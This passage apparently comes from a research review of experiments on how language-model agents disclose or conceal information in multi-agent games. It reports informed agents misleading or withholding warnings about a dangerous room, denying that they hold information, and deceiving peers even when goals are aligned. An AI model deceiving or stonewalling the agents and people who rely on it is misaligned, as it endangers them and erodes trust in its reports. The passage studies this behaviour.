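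In 392 games played by eight models, the informed agent misled the others or withheld what it knew 73 percent of the time. Even when it named the dangerous room outright, at least one other agent entered that room in 81 percent of games, compared with 95 percent of all other games. Among agents that received an honest warning, those that voiced doubts entered the room 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those that did not. The doubts may not have caused the difference, since the models varied in other ways too.

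The researchers then told all the agents that one of them knew which room was dangerous, without saying which agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games in which anyone entered the dangerous room fell from 88 percent to 0.4 percent.

Unraveling also requires the receiver to know that the sender has information. In these games, that knowledge seems to have worked by making agents ask who was informed. But an informed agent could deny having information, and the others couldn't disprove the denial. Informed agents denied it in 39 games, mostly when Grok 4.6 had that role.

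The original prompt may have encouraged silence, because it told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret and told everyone to maximise their score. Higher stakes had much less effect than the announcement. When the researchers told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 became much less deceptive, and it still deceived the others in 76 percent of its games.

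### Agents that reveal too much

In other experiments, agents revealed information that they might have done better to withhold. Buyers in a supply chain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) could describe their type but not prove it. A language model classified about half of their messages as honestly revealing their type and at most 4 percent as posing as the other type.

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) uses a game in which several agents share a secret and try to identify an impostor who doesn't know it. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the impostor but gave the secret away to it. If senders disclose bad news as freely as these models disclosed the secret, receivers have less reason to be suspicious of silence. A receiver would need to know whether it was facing a sender like these models or one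 like Grok in MixTalk.

Shared interests can make cheap talk believable, but they don't guarantee honesty. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation without mentioning deception or strategy. They classified 29 percent of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned and 22 percent when the agents were competing.

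Most of these experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. *Who Should Know What?* studies newer ones, including GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, in trades of two resources between copies of the same model. The agents knew either how the other side ranked the resources or exactly how much it valued each. Knowing exact values rather than rankings lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98 to 91 percent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 percent.

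The models also differed when they bargained over a single good. An equal split scored 1 and a failed negotiation scored 0. When the agents knew only whether a deal was possible, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both averaged 0.71 in negotiations of up to six messages. When they knew each other's exact values, GPT-6 Sol's average rose to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell to 0.17. An agent deciding how much to prove may therefore need to know which model it is bargaining with.
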